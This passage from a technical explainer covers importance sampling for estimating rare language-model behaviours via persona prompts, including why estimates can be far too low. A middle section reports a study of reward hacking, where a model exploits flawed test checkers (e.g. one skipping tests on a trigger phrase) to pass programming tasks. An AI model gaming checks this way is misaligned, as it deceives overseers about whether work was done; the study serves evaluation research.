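The normal curve also has thin tails. It accounts for many small differences between the persona and the default, but not for a single word, or a whole kind of hit, that the persona almost never produces. It also assumes that all hits have the same length. The table is best read as a warning that noise grows with length, not as a set of predictions for particular prompts.

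The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is exactly the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the text before it. Xun and colleagues cite this as one reason why every method they tested did worse on responses of up to 2,048 tokens than on 50-token ones. But the number of samples needed doesn't have to grow explosively with length, because the divergence per token can be kept small. Yang and colleagues trained the proposal model's weights with a penalty on divergence at every token, which a persona prompt lacks. For events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the typical number of draws they needed to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of runs rose only from about 350 at 10 tokens to about 1,100 at 50.

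### How many draws are enough

Variance is a strict standard for this estimate and may be the wrong one, because very rare outcomes can dominate it. Suppose r is close to 1 for nearly all of the default model's hits, but is a billion for one in 1,000 of them. Then 1 + χ² is about a million, and a 10% relative standard error would require 100 million hits. Yet a tester with 1,000 hits will almost certainly see none with the large r and will get an estimate about 0.1% too low, which is a negligible error. The variance is so large because roughly one such experiment in a billion includes a hit with the large r, which makes its estimate about a million times too high.

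KL takes the logarithm first, so the same group adds only about 0.02 to it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under certain conditions the necessary and sufficient number of draws is roughly the exponential of a KL divergence. For a rare event, the relevant one is L = KL(p_S‖q), the divergence of the entire persona distribution from the default model's hits. By the identity above,

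e^L = e^(KL(p_S‖q_S))/q(S).

This has the same form as the variance formula, with e^KL in place of 1 + χ². It gives about 50 draws for the nasty bartender and 14 for the mild one. Since naive sampling has L = −ln p(S), reweighting needs fewer draws than naive sampling by this formula only when e^KL is below q(S)/p(S).

The theorem has two halves. If n = e^(L+t), the average relative error is at most

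e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln(p_S(y)/q(y)) > L + t/2),

where the probability is over hits y of the default model. If instead n = e^(L−t), the chance that the estimate reaches even half of p(S) is at most

e^(−t/2) + 2·P(ln(p_S(y)/q(y)) ≤ L − t/2).

Both bounds are useful only if the probabilities in them are small, which requires the theorem's condition that the log-ratio stay close to its average L for nearly all of the default model's hits. Otherwise, e^L is a poor guide to the number of persona hits needed. In the 400-token example above, the forward KL is 10, but the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The range within one standard deviation of the average corresponds to sample sizes from 250 to 2 million hits. Half of the default model's hits have an r above 22,000, and a sample of 22,000 persona hits would most likely contain none of them. The estimate would then tend to be too low,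 and the error can be hard to notice.

Even where the condition holds, the theorem gives only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate of the number of draws needed. Reducing e^(−t/4) to 0.1 takes 10,000 × e^L draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that their bounds may not be tight and that they did not try to find the best ones.

Beh and colleagues replaced the condition on averages with an exact one. Over a series of ever harder problems, the estimate converges to the true rate, in relative terms, if and only if p_S(y)/(n·q(y)) shrinks to zero for nearly every hit the default model would write. They state this for continuous variables, but the proof doesn't seem to depend on that. In practice, the tester needs enough draws from the persona to expect a good number of each kind of default hit that matters. The nasty bartender quotes a lyric in 0.9% of replies, so 100 draws contain about one quotation,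 and the tester needs many more. Beh and colleagues also show that the estimate can fail to converge even as the number of hits grows without limit, as when a tester collects thousands of insults but no quotations.

#### How far apart the two standards can be

Jensen's inequality guarantees that e^KL never exceeds 1 + χ², so the number of draws required based on the variance is never smaller than the number based on the KL, and it can be arbitrarily larger. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the mean squared error is infinite while the KL is finite. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, all with positive probability, so the variance of the estimate is always finite, though it can still be extremely large.

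Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap between the KL and variance standards with coin tosses. Suppose each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the tester uses these samples to study a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Their formulas give about 10¹⁶ samples by the KL standard and about 3 × 10²¹ by the variance standard. They conclude that variance is a poor measure of accuracy when the weights have long tails.

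The variance still matters. The KL standard gives the number of draws at which the estimate starts to be roughly right, and the variance gives some indication of how quickly it improves after that. Beh and colleagues studied a standard test problem with normal distributions, where naive sampling needs many more than 1/p(S) draws and a well-chosen proposal needs only a small fraction as many. But the proposal's weights are so heavy-tailed that they suspect naive sampling converges faster once both methods have enough draws. This conjecture concerns sample sizes that someone measuring a rate of one in a million will probably never reach. For persona prompts, getting the order of magnitude right is usually the harder problem.

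### Effective sample size

A tester can't compute χ² directly, because it depends on hits the sample may not contain, but the spread of the observed weights gives an estimate of it. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

with both sums over the hits. Suppose that 50 draws yield five hits, with weights of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 millionths. The weights add up to 20 and their squares to 206, so the effective sample size is 400/206, or about 1.9. The five hits carry about as much information as two hits of equal weight. If all five weights were the same, it would be 5. Multiplying every weight by a constant changes nothing, so the measure reacts only to the differences between hits.

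The standard error from the last section, divided by the estimate, is exactly √(1/ESS − 1/n), where ESS is the effective sample size. Here that is √(0.515 − 0.02), or 70%. For small hit rates, an effective sample size of 100 gives a relative error of about 10%, as 100 hits do in naive sampling. As the sample grows, the effective sample size divided by the number of hits approaches 1/(1 + χ²). For the nasty bartender this ratio is 1/81, so 8,000 hits give an effective sample size of about 100.

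Many software packages compute the effective sample size over all the draws instead of only the hits, which measures something different. In the last section's example of 200 equally weighted hits and 800 in-character misses, the effective sample size over all the draws is about 816, but it falls to 1 if one ordinary reply replaces a miss. The effective sample size over the hits is 200 in both cases.

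A low value over the hits reliably indicates a problem, but a high value is weaker evidence that there is none. Yang and colleagues point out that if the sample misses some kinds of hit, the true χ² can be arbitrarily large without any effect on the observed weights.

### Why persona prompts write the wrong hits

A persona prompt changes far more than the behaviour it is meant to bring out. Xun and colleagues asked a small model to list major social networking tools and looked for replies that mention ChatGPT, which the model gives about once in 20,000 tries. In their sample default reply, the model sorts the tools into categories and lists ChatGPT under artificial intelligence. Under system prompts meant to encourage the mention, replies instead began "I am ChatGPT" or "As ChatGPT". The model was announcing a role, which it has little reason to do when it hasn't been given one.

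Tone has the same effect. When asked whether it is healthy to feel empathy for suffering video game characters, the default model swears in about 1 reply in 56,000. The printed example of such a reply is measured and approving, and quotes an angry *Call of Duty* fan. The reply written under the persona prompt opens with "dude", drops its capital letters and swears at the reader. Almost every word in that style is improbable under the default model, and these low probabilities multiply from the first token on.

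Exaggerated hits mostly waste draws. Suppose 90% of a persona's hits are theatrical ones that the default model would almost never write, and the other 10% follow the behaviour posterior exactly. The theatrical hits get weights near zero, so the effect is like having a hit rate ten times lower, and 1 + χ² is about 10. Forward KL would be only 2.3 nats, while reverse KL would be perhaps 18 nats and would overstate the harm.

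The more serious problem arises when a persona prompt makes a behaviour much more common overall but makes the default model's own version of it rarer. For example, the instruction that produces a profane rant also suppresses the calm answer that quotes a swear word. This seems to have happened in the video game example. Under the prompt that Xun and colleagues' best selection method picked, 22% of replies contained the profanity, over 12,000 times the default rate. But the forward KL was about 21 nats, which implies that the default model's profane replies were typically about 87,000 times less likely under the persona than without it.

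## Why an estimate can be far too low without showing it

When a persona prompt makes the default model's usual form of a behaviour rarer, the estimate of the default rate is almost always too low, even though the estimator is unbiased. An unbiased estimator is correct on average over all possible experiments, and a few extremely high estimates, which a tester will probably never see, can bring that average up to the true rate.

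### Two routes to the same behaviour

Suppose the default model can arrive at profanity in two ways. Route A is an insult and route B is a quoted lyric.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |
| Persona probability | 0.5 | 0.000000001 |
| Importance weight | 0.000002 | 9,000 |

The default rate is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. In 1,000 persona draws, the tester should see about 500 hits, all by route A. The estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.000001, which is ten times too low. The standard error that the tester calculates from the data is only about 3% of the estimate.

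A route-B hit turns up in about one such experiment in a million. When it does, its weight of 9,000, divided by the 1,000 draws, adds 9 to the estimate, which is impossible for a probability. The average over all experiments is therefore 0.000001 + 9/1,000,000 = 0.00001, which equals the default rate. Naive sampling works better than the persona here, because a million draws in the default context would give about nine route-B hits, while it takes about a billion persona draws to get one.

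The estimate can't be negative and its average is the default rate, p(S), so by Markov's inequality it exceeds k times p(S) with probability at most 1/k. No similar bound limits how often it falls far below p(S). A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p(S) is at least one twentieth of the estimate, but the estimate alone gives no upper limit.

Xun and colleagues derive a limit on how far the estimate can fall short. The estimate can't be lower than p(S) × e^(−KL), where KL is the reverse KL measured on the same hits. In the two-route example, the reverse KL is about 2.3 nats, which allows a shortfall of a factor of ten, and the actual shortfall is that large. But calculating the reverse KL requires knowing p(S), so the limit can't be used to check a new estimate.

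Their measurements show the same tendency to underestimate. They estimated known rates with 960 draws from each of 4,968 proposals, including system prompts, steered models and trained models. For the 1,394 proposals that needed fewer than 960 draws by the KL standard, the median estimate was about 7% too low. Estimates from the others were mostly too low as well, and the shortfall grew with the number of draws a proposal needed.

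### Estimating reward hacking during training

In April 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a study of early signs of reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The group wanted to know whether importance sampling could reveal a growing tendency to hack while hacks were still too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

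The study used about 1,200 programming problems, each with a deliberately flawed checker and a hint about the flaw. One kind of checker skips all its tests if the submitted code contains a certain phrase. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker and failed a sound one. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that reasons before it answers, on some kinds of exploit and saved copies (checkpoints) during training. To get reference rates for other kinds of exploit, EleutherAI ran each problem 64 times at the early checkpoints and 3 times at the later ones.

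For the proposal distribution, EleutherAI trained another copy of the model, the donor, to write exploits without reasoning. When the donor reasoned before answering, it still produced exploits about 34% of the time, and the plan was generally explicit in its reasoning. EleutherAI inserted the opening words of this reasoning at the start of a checkpoint's own reasoning and let the checkpoint finish. Each sample's weight is the probability of the inserted words under the checkpoint divided by their probability under the donor. The probabilities of the later words cancel because the checkpoint writes them in both cases.

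| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

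The estimates for the first three checkpoints are roughly two to five orders of magnitude too low. Estimates come close to the measured rate only once exploits are common enough to count. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, so it could be wrong by a factor of several, but not by a factor of 100,000.

The noise was visible here, unlike in the two-route example. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the measured rate rose by half while the estimate fell a thousandfold. EleutherAI explains that each early estimate typically came from one to ten successful exploits with very uneven weights. A tester would have known not to trust these estimates, but couldn't have told from them how much higher the real rate was.

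To find out what the proposal had missed, EleutherAI took the exploits that the checkpoints produced without any inserted text and searched the reasoning behind them for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning. At checkpoint 44, 16.7% of 192 had none, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. Early exploits mostly followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. The inserted text talked about exploiting the problem from the start, which the model rarely did at that stage.

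Four kinds of exploit, generally the more complicated ones, fit this explanation. The model never produced them before checkpoint 25, perhaps because they are hard to find by chance, and at that checkpoint the estimate for them was only 18% below the measured rate. But it was five times too low again at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI also notes that the estimates for all kinds of exploit improved around checkpoint 25, so the close estimate for these four may be only weak evidence for the explanation.

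The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. When the fit included checkpoints up to the later of two cutoffs, all six cases that passed 10% had higher slopes than all ten that didn't. A plausible reason is that the estimate follows the rate of deliberate-looking exploits, which grows during training even while it remains a small part of the total. But the test was easy, because the method mostly had to tell two very different models apart. Eight of the ten cases that didn't pass 10% came from a control model that had never trained on exploits.

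EleutherAI used inserted reasoning prefixes as proposals, not personas, so the sizes of its errors are weak evidence about persona prompts. A five-word prefix adds only a few factors to the weight, whereas a persona prompt affects every token of the response. A persona can also be subtler than an announced plan to cheat, and one like "You are a rushed programmer who cuts corners" might lead to accidental exploits too. The coverage problem still applies to personas. A prompt that asks for a behaviour tends to produce deliberate versions of it, so if the default model mostly shows the behaviour by accident, the estimate will leave out most of the rate.

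### Why the apparent error stays small

Both the sample variance and the effective sample size depend only on the weights of the sampled responses. In the two-route example, all 500 hits have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 500, the best possible value. Drawing 10,000 responses instead of 1,000 shrinks the apparent error from 3% to 1%, but the estimate stays at the same wrong value. Repeating the experiment with the same persona also gives that value.

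The warning signs appear only when the persona takes route B often enough for it to turn up. Here is the same example with different persona probabilities for route B:

| Persona probability of route B | Weight of a route-B hit | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 draws | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 9,000 | 1 in a million | 10 times too low, apparent error 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 1% | 10 times too low, apparent error 3% |
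| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 63% | Between 10 times too low and 3 times too high |
| 1 in 10 | 0.00009 | Almost 100% | About right, apparent error 8% |

In the third row, a single route-B hit cuts the effective sample size from 500 to about 1.2, but the 37% of testers who get no route-B hit still see 500. The correct estimate in the last row has a larger apparent error than the wrong estimates in the first two rows, so choosing the persona with the smallest error bar would select one that gives a wrong estimate.

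*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) shows this with a distribution that has eight separate clusters. A sampler that reproduced one cluster perfectly and none of the others had an effective sample size of at least 98% of the maximum, even though it missed 87% of the probability. Neural networks trained to sample from such a distribution found two of the eight clusters. Their effective sample sizes were 91% to 97% of the maximum, and they missed 78% to 87% of the probability. Effective sample size is low when a sampler scatters its draws over improbable regions, but it can stay high when the sampler misses whole clusters.

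Specialists in rare-event simulation knew about this problem before anyone applied these methods to language models. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), on testing safety-critical systems, describes a case in which all the samples land near the one route the designer considered. The estimate is then too low and its measured error is small, even though the estimator is unbiased. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives an example in which an event has four equally likely routes, and a sampler aimed at one of them settles at a quarter of the true probability. According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025), practitioners still often use the sample variance to decide whether they have enough draws.

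### Looking for a missed route

If a persona never takes a route, its samples contain no evidence of that route, so the tester needs another source. One option is calibration, which means testing the method on cases where hits are common enough to count. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates for harmful requests with counts from 10,000 default draws per request and found that most agreed well. But they excluded requests with no hits in those draws, so the comparison covers only rates of about 1 in 10,000 and above.

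Some of their estimates are far below that. For one request to the model Phi-4, they report a harm probability of 5 in a trillion, but 1.5 in 1,000 for a reworded version of the same request. The low figure may be right, but it could also result from a missed route, and 10,000 default draws without a hit can't distinguish 5 in a trillion from 1 in 100,000.

Calibrating the method on cases where the behaviour is common is informative only if the model produces the behaviour in the same ways when it is rare, which was not the case in EleutherAI's study. The method was within a factor of 2.5 at checkpoint 100, so calibrating it there would have given no warning that it was off by a factor of 100,000 at checkpoint 1.

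A check that takes less computation, and is probably the best one, is to take any hits already known from the default context and score them under the persona. The tester computes each hit's importance weight and compares it with the sum of all the weights in the persona sample. If a single known hit has a larger weight than the whole sample, the sample is too small to cover responses like it. In the two-route example, the weights of the 500 persona hits add up to 0.001, and a known route-B hit has a weight of 9,000. Checking one default hit chosen at random would reveal the problem nine times out of ten and requires scoring that hit only twice.

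The hits are hard to get. If ten random default hits all passed the check, the tester could say with 95% confidence that responses that would fail it make up less than about 26% of the default model's hits. But at a default rate of 1 in 100,000, finding ten hits takes about a million draws, and by then the tester could estimate the rate by counting. The check is most useful when the tester has only one or two hits, or wants to use the same few to test many personas. Hits are easier to get from user logs, but those usually answer a different message, and people are more likely to have reported the blatant ones.

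Testers without any default hits can compare dissimilar personas. A second persona that takes route B half the time would give an estimate of 0.000009, nine times the first persona's. When such estimates disagree by more than their apparent errors, the higher one is usually closer to the truth, because large overestimates are rare. But trying a hundred personas and reporting the highest estimate makes a large overestimate more likely. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the highest of m estimates exceeds k times the default rate can be as large as m/k.

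Agreement between estimates from different personas is weaker evidence than disagreement, because personas written by one person or one language model may share the same idea of what the behaviour looks like. Ten characters who enjoy swearing, for example, will probably all fail to quote lyrics that contain swearing. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proves that a mixture of proposals is efficient if it includes every important route to the event. That guarantee doesn't extend to personas, because nobody can list every route by which a language model might write something harmful.

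#### The Pareto-tail diagnostic

Statisticians also have a test for weights that are too uneven to trust, which measures how quickly the largest weights become rarer as they get larger. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) recommends fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest min(S/5, 3√S) of S weights and reporting its shape parameter, k̂. For 1,000 weights, this means fitting the largest 95. A higher k̂ means a heavier tail. The fitted distribution has infinite variance when k̂ is at least 0.5, and its mean is also infinite when k̂ is at least 1.

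*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) reports that estimates are very stable when k̂ is below 1/3 and usable up to about 0.7 if the largest weights are smoothed, but that above 0.7 neither the estimate nor its error bar is reliable. It recommends calculating k̂ for the quantity being averaged as well as for the raw weights. Here that quantity is the weight for a hit and 0 for a miss, so its tail consists of the largest weights among the hits.

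The diagnostic works for weights that spread out gradually, as they do when many small token differences add up. The largest weights in the sample then give some indication of the larger ones it missed. But the diagnostic can't detect a separate route to the behaviour that the sample missed entirely. In the two-route example, the 500 sampled weights are equal, so they have no tail to fit and give no sign of a weight of 9,000. Smoothing doesn't help either, because it never raises a weight above the largest one in the sample. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) states that no modification of the weights can correct for a proposal that is too far from the target. A k̂ above 0.7 is a good reason to reject an estimate, but a low k̂ doesn't show that the persona has covered the behaviour.

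### Scoring a method over repeated runs

When the default rate is known, as in a benchmark, researchers can run an estimator many times and measure its typical error. They usually score it by the relative mean squared error, the average of (p̂(S)/p(S) − 1)². Yang and colleagues explain that this score is misleading for rare events because an underestimate contributes at most 1, while an overestimate can contribute far more. An estimate 10 times too high contributes 81, and one 100 times too high contributes 9,801.

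In the two-route example with 1,000 draws, nearly every run gives an estimate ten times too low, with a squared error of 0.81. The true mean squared error is about 810,000, because of the one run in a million that includes a route-B hit. A researcher who repeats the experiment a hundred times will almost certainly measure a mean squared error of 0.81. Naive sampling with 1,000 draws has a true mean squared error of about 100, so the persona would appear to be over a hundred times better.

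Yang and colleagues found a similar case in their data. Among the words they tested, the worst estimates were for an obscure word with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. These estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet the same word showed the largest improvement over naive sampling, as measured by relative mean squared error.

The paper on Iterative Unalignment therefore evaluates the method by quantile log error. The error for each run is the absolute value of log₁₀(p̂(S)/p(S)), where p̂(S) is the estimate and p(S) is the true probability. It equals 1 when the estimate is ten times too high or too low. The quantile log error is the 95th percentile of these errors across all runs, so a score of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that finds no hits in more than 5% of runs gets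 an infinite score.

With a million draws per run, the two-route persona scores about 1, because its estimate is still ten times too low in 99.9% of runs. Naive sampling scores 0.3, which is an error of a factor of two. The score therefore ranks naive sampling higher, which is right for someone who wants a single dependable estimate. But the score ignores the worst 5% of runs, so a method could be wildly wrong in one run out of 25 without changing its score.

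A tester can't use quantile log error to check whether a particular estimate is wrong, because calculating it requires the true rate. Yang and colleagues mostly used events such as the appearance of a given word, whose probability they could work out precisely from the model's token probabilities. When a judge model defines the behaviour, the reference rate has to come from counting how often the behaviour appears in sampled responses. For a rate of 1 in a billion, they estimate that 10% precision would take about 100 billion responses.

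### When the judge is wrong

After reweighting, a single false positive can outweigh all the real hits combined, whereas in naive sampling every false positive counts the same. Suppose 1,000 persona draws include 200 real hits, each with a weight of 0.00005, which gives the correct default rate of 1 in 100,000. The sample also includes one harmless reply that the model is as likely to write by default as under the persona, so its weight is 1. If the judge flags that reply by mistake, the estimate rises to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high.

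Averaged over all experiments, reweighted false positives inflate the estimate by the judge's false-positive rate in the default context, as they would in naive sampling. With a strong persona, though, this error is concentrated in a few experiments, where it is large. The persona hardly ever writes an ordinary reply, so most experiments contain none of these false positives, and their estimates are closer to the truth than the average estimate is.

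A person can catch the false positives that matter by reading the hits in order of weight, largest first. In the example above, one response accounts for 99% of the estimate, so reading that response is enough. False negatives take more work because the procedure doesn't normally score misses in the default context. To find the ones that matter, a tester has to score the misses too and read those with the largest weights. Removing false positives without looking for false negatives will push the estimate down.

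A judge may also treat persona text and default text differently. Its verdict must depend only on the user's message and the reply, because the estimator compares the probabilities of the same text in two contexts. If the judge's input includes the persona prompt, it may accept as role play an insult it would otherwise flag, and the estimate then no longer refers to a single set S. Leaving the persona prompt out of the judge's input prevents this.

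A judge that can't see the prompt can still be less accurate on one kind of text than the other. A theatrical rant is easier to classify than a calm answer that slips in the same harmful advice, but the calm answer probably has the larger weight. A judge could agree with human readers on 99% of a persona's hits and still be wrong about the few that determine the estimate. It therefore makes sense to count each response in proportion to its weight when measuring the judge's accuracy.

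Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation of their estimates, and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful outputs that a judge doesn't recognise. In their tests for sycophancy and hallucination, a response counted only if the judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. This keeps garbled text from counting as a hit, but it also changes the definition of S, so the resulting default rate leaves out incoherent replies that show the trait.

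## Writing and selecting persona prompts

The best possible proposal is the behaviour posterior, the default model's own distribution of hits. Every draw from it is a hit, and every hit has the same weight:

w(y) = p(y)/p_S(y) = p(y) × p(S)/p(y) = p(S).

The variance is zero, so one draw would be enough. But computing p_S(y) requires p(S), which is the quantity the tester is trying to estimate. Drawing from the posterior is also hard. The obvious way is naive sampling, and Angell and colleagues call the task generally intractable.

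A persona can fall well short of this and still be very good. If it made every hit exactly 10,000 times more likely, all the hits would have equal weights and the only noise would come from the number of hits. Yang and colleagues describe much the same goal, which is for the proposal to raise the probability of everything that shows the behaviour by similar factors. Real prompts only approximate a perfect persona prompt, which would make every reply contain a swear word and change nothing else about how the model writes.

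### Three kinds of prompt

There are roughly three ways to make a behaviour more likely with a system prompt. For profanity, they might look like this:

- Naming the behaviour: "Use a swear word in your reply."
- Describing a character who would show it: "You are a bitter bartender who swears at his customers."
- Describing a situation in which it would be natural: "You answer questions for a music site that prints lyrics uncensored."

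Bare instructions, characters and situations probably fail in different ways. A model given only an instruction to swear may do so conspicuously, putting the swear word where the default model never would. A character affects the tone of every sentence in the reply. A situation can leave the tone unchanged and prompt swearing for the same reason it occasionally occurs by default. However, the tester has to guess that reason, and the reply may mention the music site in the prompt.

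Most of this section is conjecture. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features of a model's environment affect its tendency towards unsanctioned behaviour, but these effect sizes don't show whether the extra hits resemble the default model's. Xun and colleagues did measure that resemblance. Their candidate prompts included personas, contexts and rules, but they compared ways of choosing prompts rather than kinds of prompt. The closest thing to a comparison of kinds is a set of four prompts for one task. The small Qwen model reviews *The Old Man and the Sea*, and any reply with an em dash counts as a hit. The default hit rate is 2.5%.

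| Prompt, in short | Hit rate | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an em dash in the first sentence | 11% | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| An assistant who uses em dashes for emotional emphasis | 17% | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| A reviewer who borrows French and German punctuation | 16% | 14.7 | 25.1 |
| A critic who puts em dashes around every heading | 99% | 23.0 | 32.9 |

The critic prompt produced em dashes far more reliably than the others, but it was the worst proposal because its replies with em dashes followed a template in the prompt that the default model is unlikely to use. Surprisingly, the bare instruction did best. This may be partly because the model mostly failed to follow it, so the replies that did contain em dashes stayed close to ordinary ones.

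That result doesn't hold everywhere. Xun and colleagues report results for five tasks. On three of them, the bare instruction had a lower forward KL than the prompt picked by their best score, and on two it had a lower reverse KL. Naming a behaviour may not work at all if the model has learned to avoid it. When they told the model to encourage the user to commit suicide, it complied too rarely to reach their 10% hit-rate threshold in any run.

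Because the evidence is thin, it seems sensible to write and test prompts of all three kinds. A tester who has one or two default hits can also use them to guide the writing. For example, someone who had seen the quoted lyric would think of the music site much sooner than someone starting from the word "profanity".

### Letting a model write the candidates

Xun and colleagues automated the search with a larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave it the rule that defines the behaviour, the user's message, the name of the model under test and the length limit, but no sample responses. It generated an explanation of the behaviour, a set of scenarios and one system prompt for each scenario. They then sampled 16 responses from the model under test with each prompt and ranked the prompts by a score computed from those responses.

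A prompt with a good score is useless if it rarely produces a hit, so the procedure has two safeguards. It ranks prompts with a hit fraction above 15% (at least three hits in 16) ahead of all others. It then requires the top prompt to produce at least 25 hits in 164 new responses. If that prompt fails, the procedure gives the next one a stricter test, and so on down the list. The tests tighten quickly enough to keep the chance of ever passing a prompt with a true hit rate of 10% or less below 5%.

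With 1,024 candidate prompts, the first round takes about 16,000 samples. The whole procedure took about 19,000 samples on one of the profanity tasks, and the same number of samples without a persona prompt would have produced about one instance of the target behavior.

### Four scores

Suppose each persona has written m responses, of which h are hits. The four main scores are listed below. In them, w(y) is the importance weight, and sums and averages are over hits.

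| Score | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | h/m | Frequent hits of any kind |
| IWAE | ln((1/m) × Σ w(y)) | A high estimate of the default rate |
| Cross-entropy criterion | Σ w(y) ln q(y) / Σ w(y), over hits from many personas | Making the default model's typical hits likely |
| EB-JC | ln(h/m) + average of ln w(y), adjusted for small samples | Hits that the default model might plausibly write |

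**IWAE** scores a persona by the logarithm of its estimate of p(S). The name comes from the importance-weighted autoencoder, a machine-learning method that uses the same expression. With unlimited draws, every persona that can write all the hits would get the same score, ln p(S), so IWAE can distinguish between them only by the errors in their estimates. Poor personas usually give estimates that are too low, so they usually score lower than good ones. But a poor persona that happens to produce one hit with a huge weight will score higher than a good one.

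**The cross-entropy criterion** estimates the average of ln q(y) over the default model's hits. Apart from a constant that all personas share, this average is −KL(p_S‖q). It is the most direct of the four scores because KL(p_S‖q) determines how many draws an estimate needs. But the default model's hits are hard to get. Xun and colleagues, who take the criterion from Angell and colleagues, put up to 512 responses from all the candidates into a shared bank and weighted the hits among them. If no candidate ever quotes a lyric, the bank contains no quotations, and a persona that makes them likely gets no higher score for it.

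It matters that all prompts are scored on the same bank of responses. When Xun and colleagues scored each prompt on its own responses instead, the chosen prompts were about as far from the behaviour posterior as those chosen by hit rate. This is probably because a persona that keeps writing nearly the same sentence gives its own hits a high probability.

**EB-JC** is a small-sample version of a score called JC, which is ln(h/m) plus the plain average of ln w(y). To see what JC measures, take a hit y and write its two probabilities as p(y) = p(S) × p_S(y) and q(y) = q(S) × q_S(y). Then

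ln w(y) = ln p(S) − ln q(S) − ln(q_S(y)/p_S(y)).

Averaged over the persona's hits, the last term becomes the reverse KL, so

E_{q_S}[ln w(y)] = ln p(S) − ln q(S) − KL(q_S‖p_S).

Adding ln q(S), which ln(h/m) estimates, leaves

JC ≈ ln p(S) − KL(q_S‖p_S).

The tester knows neither term on the right. But p(S) is the same for every persona, so the persona with the highest JC has the lowest reverse KL, apart from sampling error. Because the hit rate cancels out, frequent hits don't raise a persona's JC, and the procedure needs a separate hit-rate test.

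EB stands for empirical Bayes, a method that corrects noisy averages by pulling them toward their group's average. If a persona has h hits with an average log-weight of a, and the average over all personas is μ, EB-JC replaces a with (h × a + κ × μ)/(h + κ). This is the same as adding κ hits with log-weight μ. The number κ is large when log-weights vary a lot within each persona and the personas' averages differ little.

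Suppose μ is −20 and κ is 4. One persona has 3 hits in 16 with an average log-weight of −12, and another has 12 hits in 16 with an average of −14. JC is slightly higher for the persona with 3 hits, at −13.7 compared with −14.3. After the correction, the scores are −18.2 and −15.8, so the persona with 12 hits is clearly ahead. In practice, Xun and colleagues found that the correction mainly raised the hit rate and made little difference to either KL.

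They also found that, of the four scores, EB-JC picked the best prompts. They credit the score to *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of unexpected model behaviour. Three people worked on both projects, so an independent comparison would be useful.

#### Two personas compared

The nasty bartender from earlier swears in 90% of replies, but only 1% of its profane replies are quotations, compared with 90% of the default model's. Suppose the music-site prompt produces profanity in 20% of replies, and 80% of those are quotations. The other assumptions are unchanged, including the default model's profanity rate of 1 in 100,000, whose natural logarithm is −11.5.

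| | Nasty bartender | Music site |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 20% |
| IWAE from 16 draws, typical value | −13.8 | −11.5 |
| Cross-entropy criterion, minus the shared constant | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| JC, with unlimited draws | −13.7 | −11.6 |
| Draws for 10% relative error | 8,900 | 430 |

Choosing by hit rate selects the bartender prompt, which needs about 20 times as many draws as the music site prompt. The other scores usually rank the music site higher. But in about 13% of batches of 16 replies, the bartender quotes a lyric. That one reply has a weight of 0.001, which raises the bartender's IWAE score to about −9.7, higher than the music site could score even if all 16 of its replies were hits.

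EB-JC has its own weakness, because it can give a good score to a persona that misses most of the behaviour. Suppose a persona's insults are exactly like the default model's, but it almost never quotes a lyric. It misses 90% of the default model's hits, yet its reverse KL is only −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. An exaggerated tone can easily add 15 or 20 nats. EB-JC therefore ranks a natural-sounding persona that covers a tenth of the behaviour above a theatrical one that covers all of it. This may often be the right choice, but a good score doesn't rule out the kind of underestimate that a missed route causes.

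### The propensity bound

JC also estimates a lower bound on the default rate, called the propensity bound (PRBO). *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, a June 2025 report from the non-profit research lab Transluce, introduced the bound. According to the *3b1b Talent* page about the lab, from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the bound covers both how often and how much a model's responses satisfy a criterion written in ordinary language.

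The derivation uses Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The default rate is the persona's hit rate times the average weight of its hits, so

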